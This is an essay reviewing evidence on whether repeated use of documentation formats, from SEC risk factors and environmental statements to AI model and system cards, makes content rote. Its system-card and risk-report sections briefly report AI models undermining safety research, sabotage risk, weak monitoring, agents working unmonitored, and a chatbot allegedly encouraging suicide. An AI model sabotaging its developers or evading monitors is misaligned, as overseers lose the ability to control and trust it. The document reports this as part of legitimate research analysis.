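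Cybersecurity offers an even cleaner starting point because the section was new. From the end of 2023, the SEC required companies to describe how they manage cyber risk and who oversees it. Haapamäki and Sihvonen, in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, examined 3,440 of these sections filed in 2024. The sections already varied a good deal in length, repetition and specificity. A company's size, finances, auditor, exposure to lawsuits and peers explained some of the variation. An earlier cyber incident made no difference, which is odd if companies were drawing on what they knew. Investors and analysts barely responded to the sections.

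Nobody had practised writing this section, so fluency with it can't explain why entries in 2024 lacked detail. The data will be more useful in a few years, when researchers can compare the same companies' fifth entries with their first. Even then, a vague entry will be hard to judge, because details of a company's defences could help an attacker.

One of Haapamäki and Sihvonen's examples shows how much the specificity of a company's disclosure depends on what it is required to report. In February 2024 the telecoms company AT&T gave a generic warning in its risk factors that cyberattacks "could have a material adverse effect", and listed malware, viruses, ransomware and other methods. In July, when a rule required it to report an actual incident, it gave the dates of the attack, where the intruders got in and which customer records they took.

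### Do investors still learn anything from risk factors?

We can't tell from word counts whether the risk sections became less useful, but share prices offer another test. The earlier finding was that prices move more when a company files a more specific risk section, but companies that write specifically might attract stronger reactions anyway. To check this, Hope and colleagues applied each company's specificity score from its 2006 filing to 2001–2004, before the section was compulsory. The scores had no association with price movements in those years, which makes it more likely that investors were responding to the words in the section. More specific sections were associated with larger price movements only among companies with little to lose from informing competitors.

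However, the response seems to have faded over time. *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* (Beatty, Cheng and Zhang, 2019) compared the first years of the requirement, 2006 to 2008, with 2009 to 2014. Share, option and bond prices reacted much less to unexpected risk disclosures in the later period. The disclosures also became a poorer guide to a company's future risk of bankruptcy. This is more serious because the bankruptcy test doesn't depend on whether investors were paying attention.

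This is some of the best evidence that fluency degrades content, since companies had plenty of practice by 2009 and what they wrote had less to do with the facts. But the financial crisis separates the two periods, and it changed both the risks and the lawyers' advice. The details also don't fit the fluency explanation well. If companies had been recycling remembered answers, the repeated passages should have lost most of their value. Beatty and colleagues found that the decline came from risk factors that were new that year and, for options and bonds, from ones that companies had dropped. Companies may have started adding warnings to protect themselves, whether or not the risk had grown.

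Repeated text can still be informative, because it makes changes stand out. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) compared the wording of American companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with that of their earlier reports. It then calculated the return from buying shares in companies that had changed little and betting against those that had changed a lot. After standard adjustments for risk, this strategy beat the market by 0.34 to 0.58 percentage points a month, or up to 7 per cent a year. Based only on changes in the risk-factor section, the figure was 1.88 points a month, or over 22 per cent a year.

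About 86 per cent of the changes were negative in tone, and companies that changed their text were more likely to have falling profits or go bankrupt later. Shares in companies that left their text alone did better than expected. Their recycled paragraphs were mostly accurate, since not much had gone wrong.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with Baxter, a maker of medical products whose 10-K had long changed little from year to year. In its 2008 report, Baxter said that it might face additional charges over its Colleague infusion pumps. In its 2009 report, it described the charges as "substantial" and added that they might include significant asset impairments. The share price did not move when Baxter filed that report in February 2010. That spring, American regulators tightened the rules on such pumps and had Baxter recall the Colleague. The shares lost more than a fifth of their value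 in the two weeks around the news.

The specificity measure would have missed this warning. The 2008 sentence has 15 words and the 2009 version has 20, and the pump is the only thing either one names. If a computer counts the pump as a specific term, the score falls from 1/15 (0.07) to 1/20 (0.05), so the entry rates as vaguer even though an author had thought about the case and changed the entry to match the facts.

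Like Baxter's investors, investors across the whole sample showed little sign of noticing the changed reports. Cohen and colleagues found no price reaction when companies filed them, and prices moved only months later, once the news came out some other way. A weak reaction on the filing date can therefore mean that readers have stopped paying attention, even if companies still put thought into the reports. This partly reconciles the study with Beatty and colleagues' findings, but it can't explain why risk factors became a poorer guide to bankruptcy. The trading results also pool twenty years, so they could hide a decline in how informative later filings were.

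### Impact assessments that outsiders grade

An environmental impact statement describes how a proposed project, such as a road or a quarry, would affect its surroundings. An expert can judge whether it covers the likely effects properly, and that judgement measures content quality more closely than any count of names and numbers.

Britain made environmental impact assessments compulsory for large projects in 1988. *EIA-Learning from Experience* (Glasson, Therivel and colleagues, 1997) examined whether the statements had improved since then. It concluded that people had learned from experience and that quality had risen, although problems remained. Part of the evidence came from questionnaires to planning officers, developers and consultants, who would naturally want to believe they had improved. The people who learned also may not have been the ones who wrote the statements. For example,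 a planning officer who has read twenty statements knows what to send back, even if each developer is submitting one for the first time.

In *The quality of Portuguese Environmental Impact Studies*, Pinho, Maia and Monterroso (2007) gave higher scores to reports from 2000–2003 than to those from the previous decade. They suspected that a change in Portuguese law in 2000 had influenced the result, so the apparent improvement may have had nothing to do with practice.

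The United States has a much longer record, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent decades grading other federal agencies' draft statements. EPA's *Environmental Impact Statement Rating System Criteria* combine letters for the project's expected effect on the environment with a number for the adequacy of the document. A rating of EC-2, for example, meant that the project raised environmental concerns and the draft did not contain enough information.

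Tzoumis and Finegold (2000), in *Looking at the quality of draft environmental impact statements over time*, examined the grades of 9,405 statements filed between 1970 and 1997. The grades declined, according to the follow-up study *Comparing the quality of draft environmental impact statements by agencies* (2007), although Tzoumis and Finegold had expected them to improve because the agencies had had nearly three decades to learn.

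Grades could have fallen even if the statements did not get worse. Tzoumis and Finegold note that top ratings became harder to achieve, and a grader who has seen thousands of statements may come to expect more. Environmental science also advanced, so a description of a river that satisfied the EPA in 1975 might have looked crude in 1995. Projects may have become more complicated too. In addition, under the criteria as they stood in 2017, a draft to which the EPA had no objections received a letter but no number, so a series based on the numbers would leave out the least troublesome projects.

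Researchers could deal with most of this by removing the dates from old and new statements and giving them to the same reviewers in random order. But they can't extend the official record, because the EPA has stopped issuing the grades, according to *EPA Clouds Transparency for Environmental Impact Statements* by NRDC, an environmental campaign group.

American agencies also have to estimate the costs and benefits of major new regulations. Hahn and Dudley (2007), in *How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?*, scored 74 of the EPA's analyses from the Reagan, first Bush and Clinton administrations against a checklist. More than 70 per cent gave no quantitative information on net benefits, and quality showed no clear trend from one administration to the next. The EPA had plenty of experience writing these analyses by the 1990s, but that experience had not brought them up to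 this basic requirement or made them steadily worse.

Ellig, McLaughlin and Morrall (2013) found that an agency's political leaning relative to the White House predicted the quality of its analysis better than experience did. *Continuity, Change, and Priorities* compared analyses that agencies had published in 2008, 2009 and 2010, a period too short for much learning or forgetting. Conservative-leaning agencies tended to do better work under President Obama, and liberal-leaning ones under President George W. Bush, probably because an agency has to argue harder when the White House doesn't already agree with it. Regulations that the Bush administration hurried out in its last months also came with weaker analysis.

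Together, the British and American results look like an early improvement followed by a plateau. That would match the sustainability reports, where the gains came in the first few years. But the British study covers the early years of a new requirement, the American ones cover mature systems, and the scoring differed. Nobody has shown both phases in a single group of authors whose work was graded.

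### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It might start with the claim that fire will not destroy an aircraft. The author divides this into smaller claims, such as that fuel will not leak into a certain compartment and that nothing there is hot enough to ignite it, and then cites an inspection or test for each. A safety case requires more reasoning than any other format discussed so far, so it should be harder to complete by rote.

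In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the independent inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had most probably touched a very hot air pipe in a compartment next to one of the tanks. The design had put the aircraft at risk for decades.

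The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. It listed the fire hazard, but BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and the hot pipe was among them. Haddon-Cave found that the company gave the ministry the impression it had finished the job. The ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards on a basis he considered unrealistic, and rated the fire risk as tolerable. QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, failed to do its job properly.

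Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. Drawing up the safety case therefore became a paperwork exercise. The consequences were fatal, but this isn't a clear case of fluency, because the aircraft had flown for most of its life without a safety case. The people involved were used to the aircraft coming home safely, and that familiarity dulled their attention, whereas in the chess experiments deep knowledge of the subject protected people. One difference is that a chess player who overlooks something usually loses the game and finds out, while thirty years of safe landings seemed to confirm that the Nimrod's operators had overlooked nothing.

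The format may have made matters worse. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and are less likely to look for evidence that it isn't. This would affect an author's first safety case as much as the tenth. On the other hand, the format did lead the people working on the Nimrod to list the hot pipe as a hazard. Somebody could have acted on that, but the organisations accepted a poor assessment of the danger.

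One disaster can't show how often this happens, because investigators read a safety case closely after a crash but seldom read one as closely when it led an engineer to fix a hazard, for example by moving a pipe.

### Paperwork that reassures

Researchers linked to Griffith University in Australia have tried to explain how safety documents can raise confidence without reducing danger. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes one form of this problem, in which an activity makes people more confident than the knowledge it produces would justify. The paper calls such an activity probatively blind. A review of the Nimrod's hazards would be probatively blind if it could only end in approval.

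Rae and Provan (2019) drew a related distinction in *Safety work versus the safety of work*. Safety work is whatever an organisation does in the name of safety, including its forms, meetings and audits. The safety of work is whether people get hurt. Organisations can have good reasons to keep up safety work even when it prevents no injuries. However much practice they have had, it brings the outside legitimacy that Meyer and Rowan described and can show staff that managers care.

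Written plans can do harm if people treat them as proof that somebody has dealt with the danger, as Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae argue in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (2022). In the welding workshop, "extend the extractor arm" might sit in the action column for a year while everyone who reads the form assumes the fume problem is being fixed. Audits may not catch this. *Audit masquerade* (2024), by the same three researchers, examined the corrective actions that followed safety audits and found that they mostly dealt with paperwork and minor matters instead of serious hazards. That fits Power's view of inspection as partly a ritual.

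Content can also get worse over the years because organisations find it much easier to add a safety procedure than to remove one, as *Safety clutter* (Rae, Provan and colleagues, 2018) points out. This is easy to confuse with an effect of fluency. After an accident, organisations introduce a new form, and nobody wants to be the person who abolished it. The same hazard ends up on several forms, and rules meant for dangerous jobs spread to harmless ones.

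Suppose a welder had half an hour a week to fill in one form in 2015, and now has the same half hour to fill in six. The welder is more practised now, but the entries will probably be thinner. A newcomer would have just as little time for each form and would be slower at filling them in.

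## Are model cards and system cards becoming box-ticking?

AI developers have had much less time to get used to their formats than writers of 10-Ks or environmental statements. Researchers, mostly at Google, proposed the model card in 2018. More than a million cards are now on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share an AI model. Published studies have so far compared cards with each other and have not followed their authors, though having so many cards in one place should make it easy to see whether authors write thinner ones as they gain practice.

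### What the nine sections ask for

Mitchell and colleagues suggested prompts for each section of a model card. Several call for a reason as well as a fact, which makes them harder to answer by rote.

| Section | What the author has to work out |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, and how this version differs from earlier ones |
| Intended use | What the model is for, who should use it, and which similar-looking uses it doesn't suit |
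| Factors | Which groups of people, equipment and surroundings might change the results, and why the tests cover only some of them |
| Metrics | Why these measures of performance and not others, and how uncertain they are |
| Evaluation data | Which test data the developer used, and why |
| Training data | The same for the training data, or at least a basic outline if the details are secret |
| Quantitative analyses | How well the model performs for each group, and for combinations of groups |
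| Ethical considerations | Who could be harmed, how badly, and what the developer did about it |
| Caveats and recommendations | What the tests missed, and what someone should test next |

Mitchell and colleagues filled in a model card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. When they broke down the results by age and sex, they found that the program often labelled older men as smiling when they weren't. A single accuracy figure for everybody would have hidden this.

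The ethics section of the same card is much weaker. It mentions only that the faces belong to celebrities and that the developers added no new information about them. It doesn't consider, for example, an employer who uses the program to check whether shop staff smile at customers. The people who wrote this entry had only just invented the format, so fluency can't explain its weakness. The template also makes weak entries easy to write, because authors who can't determine the risks may note that they considered them but that they remain unknown.

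A second example covers two versions of a program that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 treated them more evenly. The same section contained a new finding for version 5 because the developers had changed the program. The format can't ensure that a section will contain new findings, and Mitchell and colleagues warned that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

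### Which sections do authors fill in?

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face in October 2022. A program searched each card for keywords to identify which sections it contained.

| Section | All cards | Cards for the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
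| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The fill rate for training sections was rising by about 0.2 per cent a week. Environmental-impact sections were also becoming more common, but the fill rates for the other sections were falling.

Authors seem to have been giving up on the harder parts of the model card, since Hugging Face's own research had found that the limitations and uses sections were the hardest to write. But the decline could easily come from a change in who was uploading models, if new uploaders took less trouble than earlier researchers. The number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks, so at any moment about half of them had arrived in the previous five months.

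The spread of two tools, AutoNLP and AutoTrain, more clearly explains most of the rise in environmental-impact sections. These tools train a model for the user and write part of its card. Of the 639 cards with such a section, 542 (84.8 per cent) contained text from one of the tools. That leaves 97 cards, or 0.3 per cent of all cards, whose authors may have written the section themselves.

Tool-generated text isn't necessarily bad. Liang and colleagues welcomed these sections because they make developers more aware of their models' carbon emissions, and a logged figure is probably better than an author's guess. But a tool can add the section without the author thinking about emissions.

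Popular models had longer and more complete cards. *Learning From the Best* (2026) describes a later study that graded cards from 0 to 5 and also found that the 1,000 most downloaded models had better cards than the 1,000 least downloaded. Disclaimers, such as a warning that the model is "not intended for production", were also more common in the cards of popular models. They appeared in 89.2 per cent of the limitations sections for the 100 most downloaded models, compared with 11.6 per cent across all cards. Such disclaimers protect the developer but don't help users predict when the model will fail.

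### Cards that arrive already written

Many developers on Hugging Face adapt other people's models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced which models were adapted from which among 1.86 million models. On average, an adapted model's card was about half as long as the card of the model it came from. About 30 per cent of the adapted models' cards contained the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

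Laufer and colleagues summarise this as "documentation thins". They follow models, whose authors often change from one generation to the next, so the thinning is not necessarily the decline that critics of templates describe. For example, a company might publish a language model with a long card, and a student might then train it further on recipes and write a shorter card. The shorter card doesn't show that anyone became careless with practice, and it may be adequate if it links to the company's card and explains what changed.

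The automatic phrases appeared only with certain kinds of adaptation, which suggests that they come from the software people use to make those adaptations. A first-time uploader can therefore publish a page of boilerplate without writing any of it.

*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes that developers generate system cards from their software records, so that the cards stay current and readers can compare versions line by line. This should work well for version numbers and test scores. It would help less with the parts of a card that require a reason, unless somebody has written the reason down.

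### Empty sections and hollow ones

A section can fail because it is empty or because its text would fit almost any model. Here are three possible entries under "limitations" for the smile detector.

| Entry | Counts as filled? | What a user learns |
|---|---|---|
| (blank) | No | Nothing |
| This model may produce biased or inaccurate results. | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Often labels older men as smiling when they are not. | Yes | When not to trust the result |

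Documentation can have most of its fields filled in and still contain little information, although the starkest figures on this need careful handling. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran a tool on the pages of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. For each model, the tool produced an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into the model. The required fields were 100 per cent complete, but the fields for model-card documentation averaged 19.5 per cent. Nearly every file had a description, but only 211 (0.22 per cent) had one with more than placeholder text.

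The perfect score for required fields means little, because these fields hold things like the file's serial number and format version, which don't depend on how well the model's author wrote the card. The placeholder descriptions may also appear because the tool failed to find a good description on the model's page.

The tool may well have missed a lot, since it found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models. Mehraj, Cao and colleagues, in *AI Model Cards*, read 90 popular cards from four websites in April 2025 and found information on intended use in 69 of them. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's method of extracting text may affect which fields appear, so their study is better evidence of what a computer can extract from model cards than of what the cards contain.

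Reading cards by hand still turned up many gaps. Of the 90 cards that Mehraj and colleagues read, 38 reported limitations, 13 discussed risks, 8 mentioned privacy and 5 were mostly empty. The cards in Nvidia's catalogue were thorough and covered privacy, safety and security, but those on Kaggle, another site for sharing models, rarely went beyond basic details and instructions. A company's own template and publishing rules evidently make a difference, as they do for auditors.

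Counting how many model cards fill in a section doesn't show whether the content is useful, so someone has to grade it. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) rated each topic in 100 Hugging Face model cards as detailed, mentioned only, or absent. More than 90 per cent of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing needs and performance measures, usually in detail. About 65 per cent covered safety testing and about 60 per cent covered bias, but often only superficially.

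Mamirov and colleagues also found 947 different section names in the material they examined, including 97 for information about how to use a model. In practice, then, model cards have no single format. An author can become fluent in their own version, but a study that pools all the cards does not measure practice with one fixed form.

Some of the gaps in model cards come from the template. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) sets out 43 requirements for documenting a model, drawn mainly from 26 AI ethics guidelines. The original model card template includes only 20 of them. Five cards that earlier studies had praised covered 13 requirements between them, and five cards for trending models covered 11. For example, none of the ten cards explained how people could understand the model's decisions, and the template doesn't include that requirement.

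Puhlfürß and colleagues found that the cards that did mention risks covered them superficially. They suspect that developers see the card as a marketing tool. Ten cards are too few to establish this, but a developer who wants to advertise a model will write a flattering card no matter how many cards they have written before.

### The missing study of authors

Sections that are left empty or filled in with little substance are evidence that practice with the format affects content only if a study follows the same authors from one card to the next. No published study appears to have done so.

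Liang and colleagues collected 32,111 model cards from 6,392 accounts, an average of five per account. Researchers could put each account's cards in date order and check whether the fifth is less specific than the first. Comparing these accounts with ones that uploaded fewer models over the same months would show how much cards were changing regardless of how many an account had written.

Copying would complicate the comparison. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) notes that cards for models in the same family are often very similar, and that an organisation tends to keep the same structure and style even for different models, as Meta did for Llama 2 and Llama 3. Two sizes of one model may need nearly identical cards. Researchers would therefore have to focus on models that differ in some important way and exclude text that a tool supplied. They would also need to know who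 used each account.

A smaller set of cards avoids most of these problems. Liang and colleagues tested whether documentation affects downloads by having one Hugging Face employee write detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The cards took about 40 minutes each and averaged just under 600 words. The team uploaded them in two batches in November 2022 and found a moderate rise in downloads compared with 92 similar models.

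Nobody seems to have checked whether the forty-second card was as good as the first. One person wrote all of them, apparently within a short period, and none of the models was the author's own product. A reviewer who knew the models but not the order of writing could grade the cards for accuracy and specificity. The results would be tentative, since they would cover only one author, but they would be much more direct evidence about fluency than another large count of empty sections.

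### Do the leading labs write by rote?

The best-known AI developers now publish system cards, which are far longer than model cards. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, by Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, lists the lengths of some of OpenAI's. The cards for GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) were one page each. GPT-4's (2023) was 60 pages, and GPT-5's (2025) was about as long. The cards for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were shorter, at 5 and 27 pages. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than 200 pages.

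Khuu and colleagues identified 74 claims about safety or capability in the GPT-5 card and inferred 22 requirements that the claims were meant to satisfy. The evidence was very uneven, with 29 claims about biological and chemical risks and only one about fairness. The card described an intention to do further research on users' emotional dependence on the chatbot but gave no measurable target.

This pattern has a simpler explanation than fluency. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires it to assess biological and chemical risks, so the staff had more results to report on those risks than in areas where the policy requires less assessment.

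The GPT-5 card was the last that OpenAI published before it was sued over the death of a 16-year-old, whom ChatGPT allegedly encouraged to take his own life. The card for GPT-5.1, which came out that November, was only five pages long, but it added tests for emotional reliance and signs of mental illness. The lawsuit may have hastened this, although OpenAI had already said it was working on the subject. Since the five-page card added detail where the much longer GPT-5 card had been vague, a drop in length is poor evidence that authors have stopped thinking.

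*Audit Cards* scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on nine items, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators had tested, but 0.35 on what access and resources they had, and 0.15 on how they had been chosen and paid. Several organisations had reports from different dates, and the next table adds up the nine scores for each of these reports to allow a rough comparison over time.

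| Organisation | Points out of 18, in order of release |
|---|---|
| Britain's AI Safety Institute, later with its American counterpart | 6, 11, 11 |
| METR | 7, 7, 8 |
| OpenAI | 8, 8 |
| Google | 9, 6, 5, 13 |
| DeepSeek | 2, 5 |

None of these organisations shows a steady decline. Google's two low scores are for Gemma, its family of smaller open models, and its high ones are for Gemini, its main product, so the importance of the product probably affects the score more than practice does. The safety institutes' last two reports scored the same as each other on every item, and so did OpenAI's two cards. This could mean they have settled on templates, but a three-point scale would miss most changes in what they wrote. The period is also short, and the survey graded how thoroughly organisations reported their tests, not how well they ran them.

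The picture is gloomier in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual index by a team led from Stanford University. The average company's score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. However, the team had introduced new questions and added companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the fall reflects a harder test and a different mix of companies as well as real changes in openness. The 2024 edition also relied on information that the companies supplied, as Mamirov and colleagues point out, so scores partly depend on how willing companies are to answer.

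*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from Simula in Norway, compares Anthropic's 2026 card for two new models with four of its earlier cards. Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination, which happens when a model's training data include questions later used to test it. Contamination can inflate test scores, so the missing details would help readers judge them.

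The same card also contained plenty that was new, including tests by Britain's AI institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to undermine AI safety research. The model had also become worse at handling conversations about self-harm and at resisting hidden instructions in the material it processes. Simula complains that Anthropic put these results quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and adds that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows similar regressions.

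A writer working by rote would probably have repeated the old contamination section and overlooked the new test results. Anthropic did the opposite, which looks more like deliberate decisions about what to publish and how to present it. Readers may be no better off, but the remedy is different, because a new author would not help if the company wanted a reassuring headline.

### One developer's risk reports

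Unlike system cards, which describe many tests, a risk report has to reach a conclusion. Anthropic has now written several about the danger that its models might act against their developers' wishes and contribute to a catastrophe. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was explicitly practice for obligations the company might later have under its own safety policy. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible".

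METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic meant the report's conclusion to cover future models too, within certain limits. This saves work and may be sound, since a model that differs little from the last one doesn't need a new argument. But fluency could easily do harm here, because if staff come to expect the answer "very low", they may be slow to notice that a new model falls outside the limits.

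Anthropic did reconsider in this case. Its 186-page report of August 2026 raised its rating of the risk from very low to low, while noting that the evidence might still support the old rating. The report also discloses embarrassing incidents specific to the company, so it is not just boilerplate. The blogger thezvi lists several of them in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including that Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that agents with access to sensitive resources had worked without monitoring or restrictions.

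Revisions can also happen quickly. METR reviewed a version of the Claude Opus 4.6 report dated 11 February 2026, then a new version it received on 3 March. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to match. A company that treated the report as a formality would have had little reason to rewrite it so soon after finishing it.

METR can judge more than the wording because Anthropic gives it nonpublic material. Its Opus 4.6 review (METR, 2026) lists the public and nonpublic evidence separately. The nonpublic material mattered in METR's October 2026 review of the August report, where examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models'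 abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

So the company knew more than it disclosed in the public report about a point that affects how far to trust its safeguards, and a word count couldn't have revealed this.

### What the law now requires

Model cards and system cards were voluntary for their first few years. They are no longer voluntary for the largest developers, which will make it harder to identify any effect of practice with the format.

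The EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation since August 2025. An annex lists what the documentation must contain, including the model's architecture, training process, data, computing power and energy use. Developers of the most capable models must also describe their evaluations and adversarial testing. This documentation is mostly for regulators and companies that build on the model, but developers must also publish a summary of the training data. The EU's code of practice also includes a Safety and Security Model Report, which is written for the regulator.

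Mamirov and colleagues based part of their scoring on a different annex, which covers high-risk AI systems, so a low score in their study doesn't mean a developer has broken the rules for general-purpose models.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers releasing a new frontier model to publish its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can put all this in a system card. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but allows developers to remove trade secrets if they describe and justify the omissions.

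Developers should now fill in some sections more often, even if they don't think harder about what they write. Few of the reports surveyed in *Audit Cards* properly explained the evaluators' role, for example, and Californian developers now have to mention it. "An independent organisation tested the model before release" might be enough to fill the section, but it leaves out how long the testers had, what access they got and who paid them.

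The rules could also make the wording more cautious, because a company that risks a penalty for a misleading statement may prefer one that nobody can prove wrong. If system cards from 2026 onwards have more boilerplate than those from 2024, legal caution will be at least as plausible a cause as the writers' growing experience.

### Practice, secrecy, deadlines and lawyers

Secrecy explains the evidence from the leading labs better than fluency does. The gaps are mostly where disclosure could harm the developer, such as evaluators' access and pay, contaminated test results and weaknesses in monitoring. If authors were writing out of habit, the routine parts of a document should be the weakest, whether or not they were sensitive. METR's private evidence is the strongest sign of secrecy, because it shows that Anthropic had relevant information and left it out. Some of those omissions may be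 justified, since details of a monitoring system could help someone evade it.

Secrecy explains much less about the gaps in ordinary model cards on Hugging Face. A student who adapts a language model usually has no trade secrets and seldom consults a lawyer. Liang and colleagues found that card authors filled in the training section most often, although a company would have most reason to keep that section vague. Lack of time, lack of interest and automatic templates are more likely reasons for these gaps.

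The effects of deadlines on model cards are hard to separate from those of practice. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in the last five months of 2025, each with its own card. When releases are frequent, staff get more practice but have less time for each document, and either could lead to a thinner card. Mamirov and colleagues say that companies rushing to release products often treat documentation as secondary, but they didn't test this explanation. One test would be to compare cards by equally experienced teams that had different amounts of time.

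Legal exposure can make developers write more defensively, and the disclaimers on popular models suggest that those with more readers do so more. But a lawsuit or a new rule can also make a company test for something it had neglected, as may have happened with emotional reliance.

Fluency is therefore a possible cause, but there is little direct evidence for it. The clearest sign would be a passage that stays the same after the facts have changed. Mamirov and colleagues say that major updates to a model rarely lead to matching changes in its documentation, but they give no figures on how often this happens or whether experienced authors do it more. Outsiders can find repeated passages by comparing successive system cards, but they usually can't tell which ones are out of date. That would take a reviewer with the kind of access METR has.

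## Do structured methods keep working for practised forecasters?

Outcomes are a much better guide to quality in forecasting than in risk assessment, where outsiders who read a system card usually can't tell which passages are wrong. Organisers of forecasting tournaments ask hundreds of questions with fixed deadlines, such as whether Russia will test an intercontinental missile by a certain date, and score every answer once the outcome is known.

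### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score. For each possible answer to a question, the scorer takes the difference between the forecaster's probability and what happened, squares it, and adds up the results:

*B* = Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to an answer, and *o* is 1 if that answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in a wrong answer scores 2. Someone who answers 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

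Suppose two people forecast whether a port strike will end by Friday. One writes: "Sixteen of the last 20 strikes here ended within a week. The union's new leader is tougher, but the port is losing more money than usual. I say 80 per cent, and would go lower if talks broke down." The other writes "Looks bad" and says 30 per cent. The strike continues past Friday. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the careful forecaster gets (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28 and the careless one gets 0.18.

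The careful forecaster may just have been unlucky, so it takes many questions to tell the careful forecaster from the careless one. If 80 per cent was the right figure, about eight in ten such strikes would end on time, and over ten strikes the careful forecaster would average 0.32 and the careless one 0.82. The score also applies only to the probability. An expert might write "Looks bad" after an hour of excellent research, so good scores don't prove that the written rationale has any content.

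### An hour of training

Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored four forecasting tournaments, each lasting most of a year. One competing team, the Good Judgment Project, used them to test whether people can learn to forecast better. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team randomly assigned volunteers to a short online course or to no training. All volunteers could see their own scores and rank, and they were paid for taking part, regardless of their accuracy.

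The course took less than an hour. By the third year it taught a ten-point checklist called CHAMPS KNOW. The C stands for comparison classes, which are similar past cases that show how often a kind of event happens. Chang and colleagues cite the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example of analysts neglecting comparison classes. By their count, only three of 18 Middle Eastern countries, or 17 per cent, had weapons of mass destruction. American analysts reported with high confidence that Iraq had them, and left no record of having considered such a figure. The low percentage was a reason to look harder at the evidence, though it couldn't have settled the question.

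| Year | Average Brier score, untrained | Average Brier score, trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10–11% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The gains were modest, but good for an hour's effort. On a yes-or-no question, improving from 0.39 to 0.34 is like raising the probability assigned to the right answer from 56 to 59 per cent.

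In the first year, the team tried two courses. One taught probability, including comparison classes, and improved scores by 10 per cent. The other taught forecasters to work through scenarios and question assumptions, much like the training intelligence analysts already received, and improved scores by 11 per cent.

### Did the benefit last?

Trained forecasters were ahead of untrained ones at both the beginning and the end of each tournament, so the hour's training still made a difference many months later. The gain was smaller in the third and fourth years, but practice with the checklist does not seem to be the reason. In the third year, trained veterans beat untrained veterans by 9 per cent, while trained newcomers beat untrained newcomers by only 3 per cent. If practice had made the checklist less effective, the gap should have been smaller among veterans.

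This doesn't show that the effect of one hour of training lasts for years. The team revised the course every year and assigned returning forecasters to the same group as before, so trained veterans presumably took a new version each time.

Experience alone made little difference. In the second year, untrained veterans and untrained newcomers both averaged 0.39, while trained veterans averaged 0.34 and trained newcomers 0.35. In the third year the newcomers were slightly ahead. But the comparison is rather unfair to the veterans. Some of the third-year newcomers had already forecast for rival teams in the same programme, and each year the project moved its top 2 per cent into elite teams of "superforecasters", which took the best people out of the veteran groups. These differences in group composition could hide a small benefit of practice, but it is harder to see how they could hide a large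 loss.

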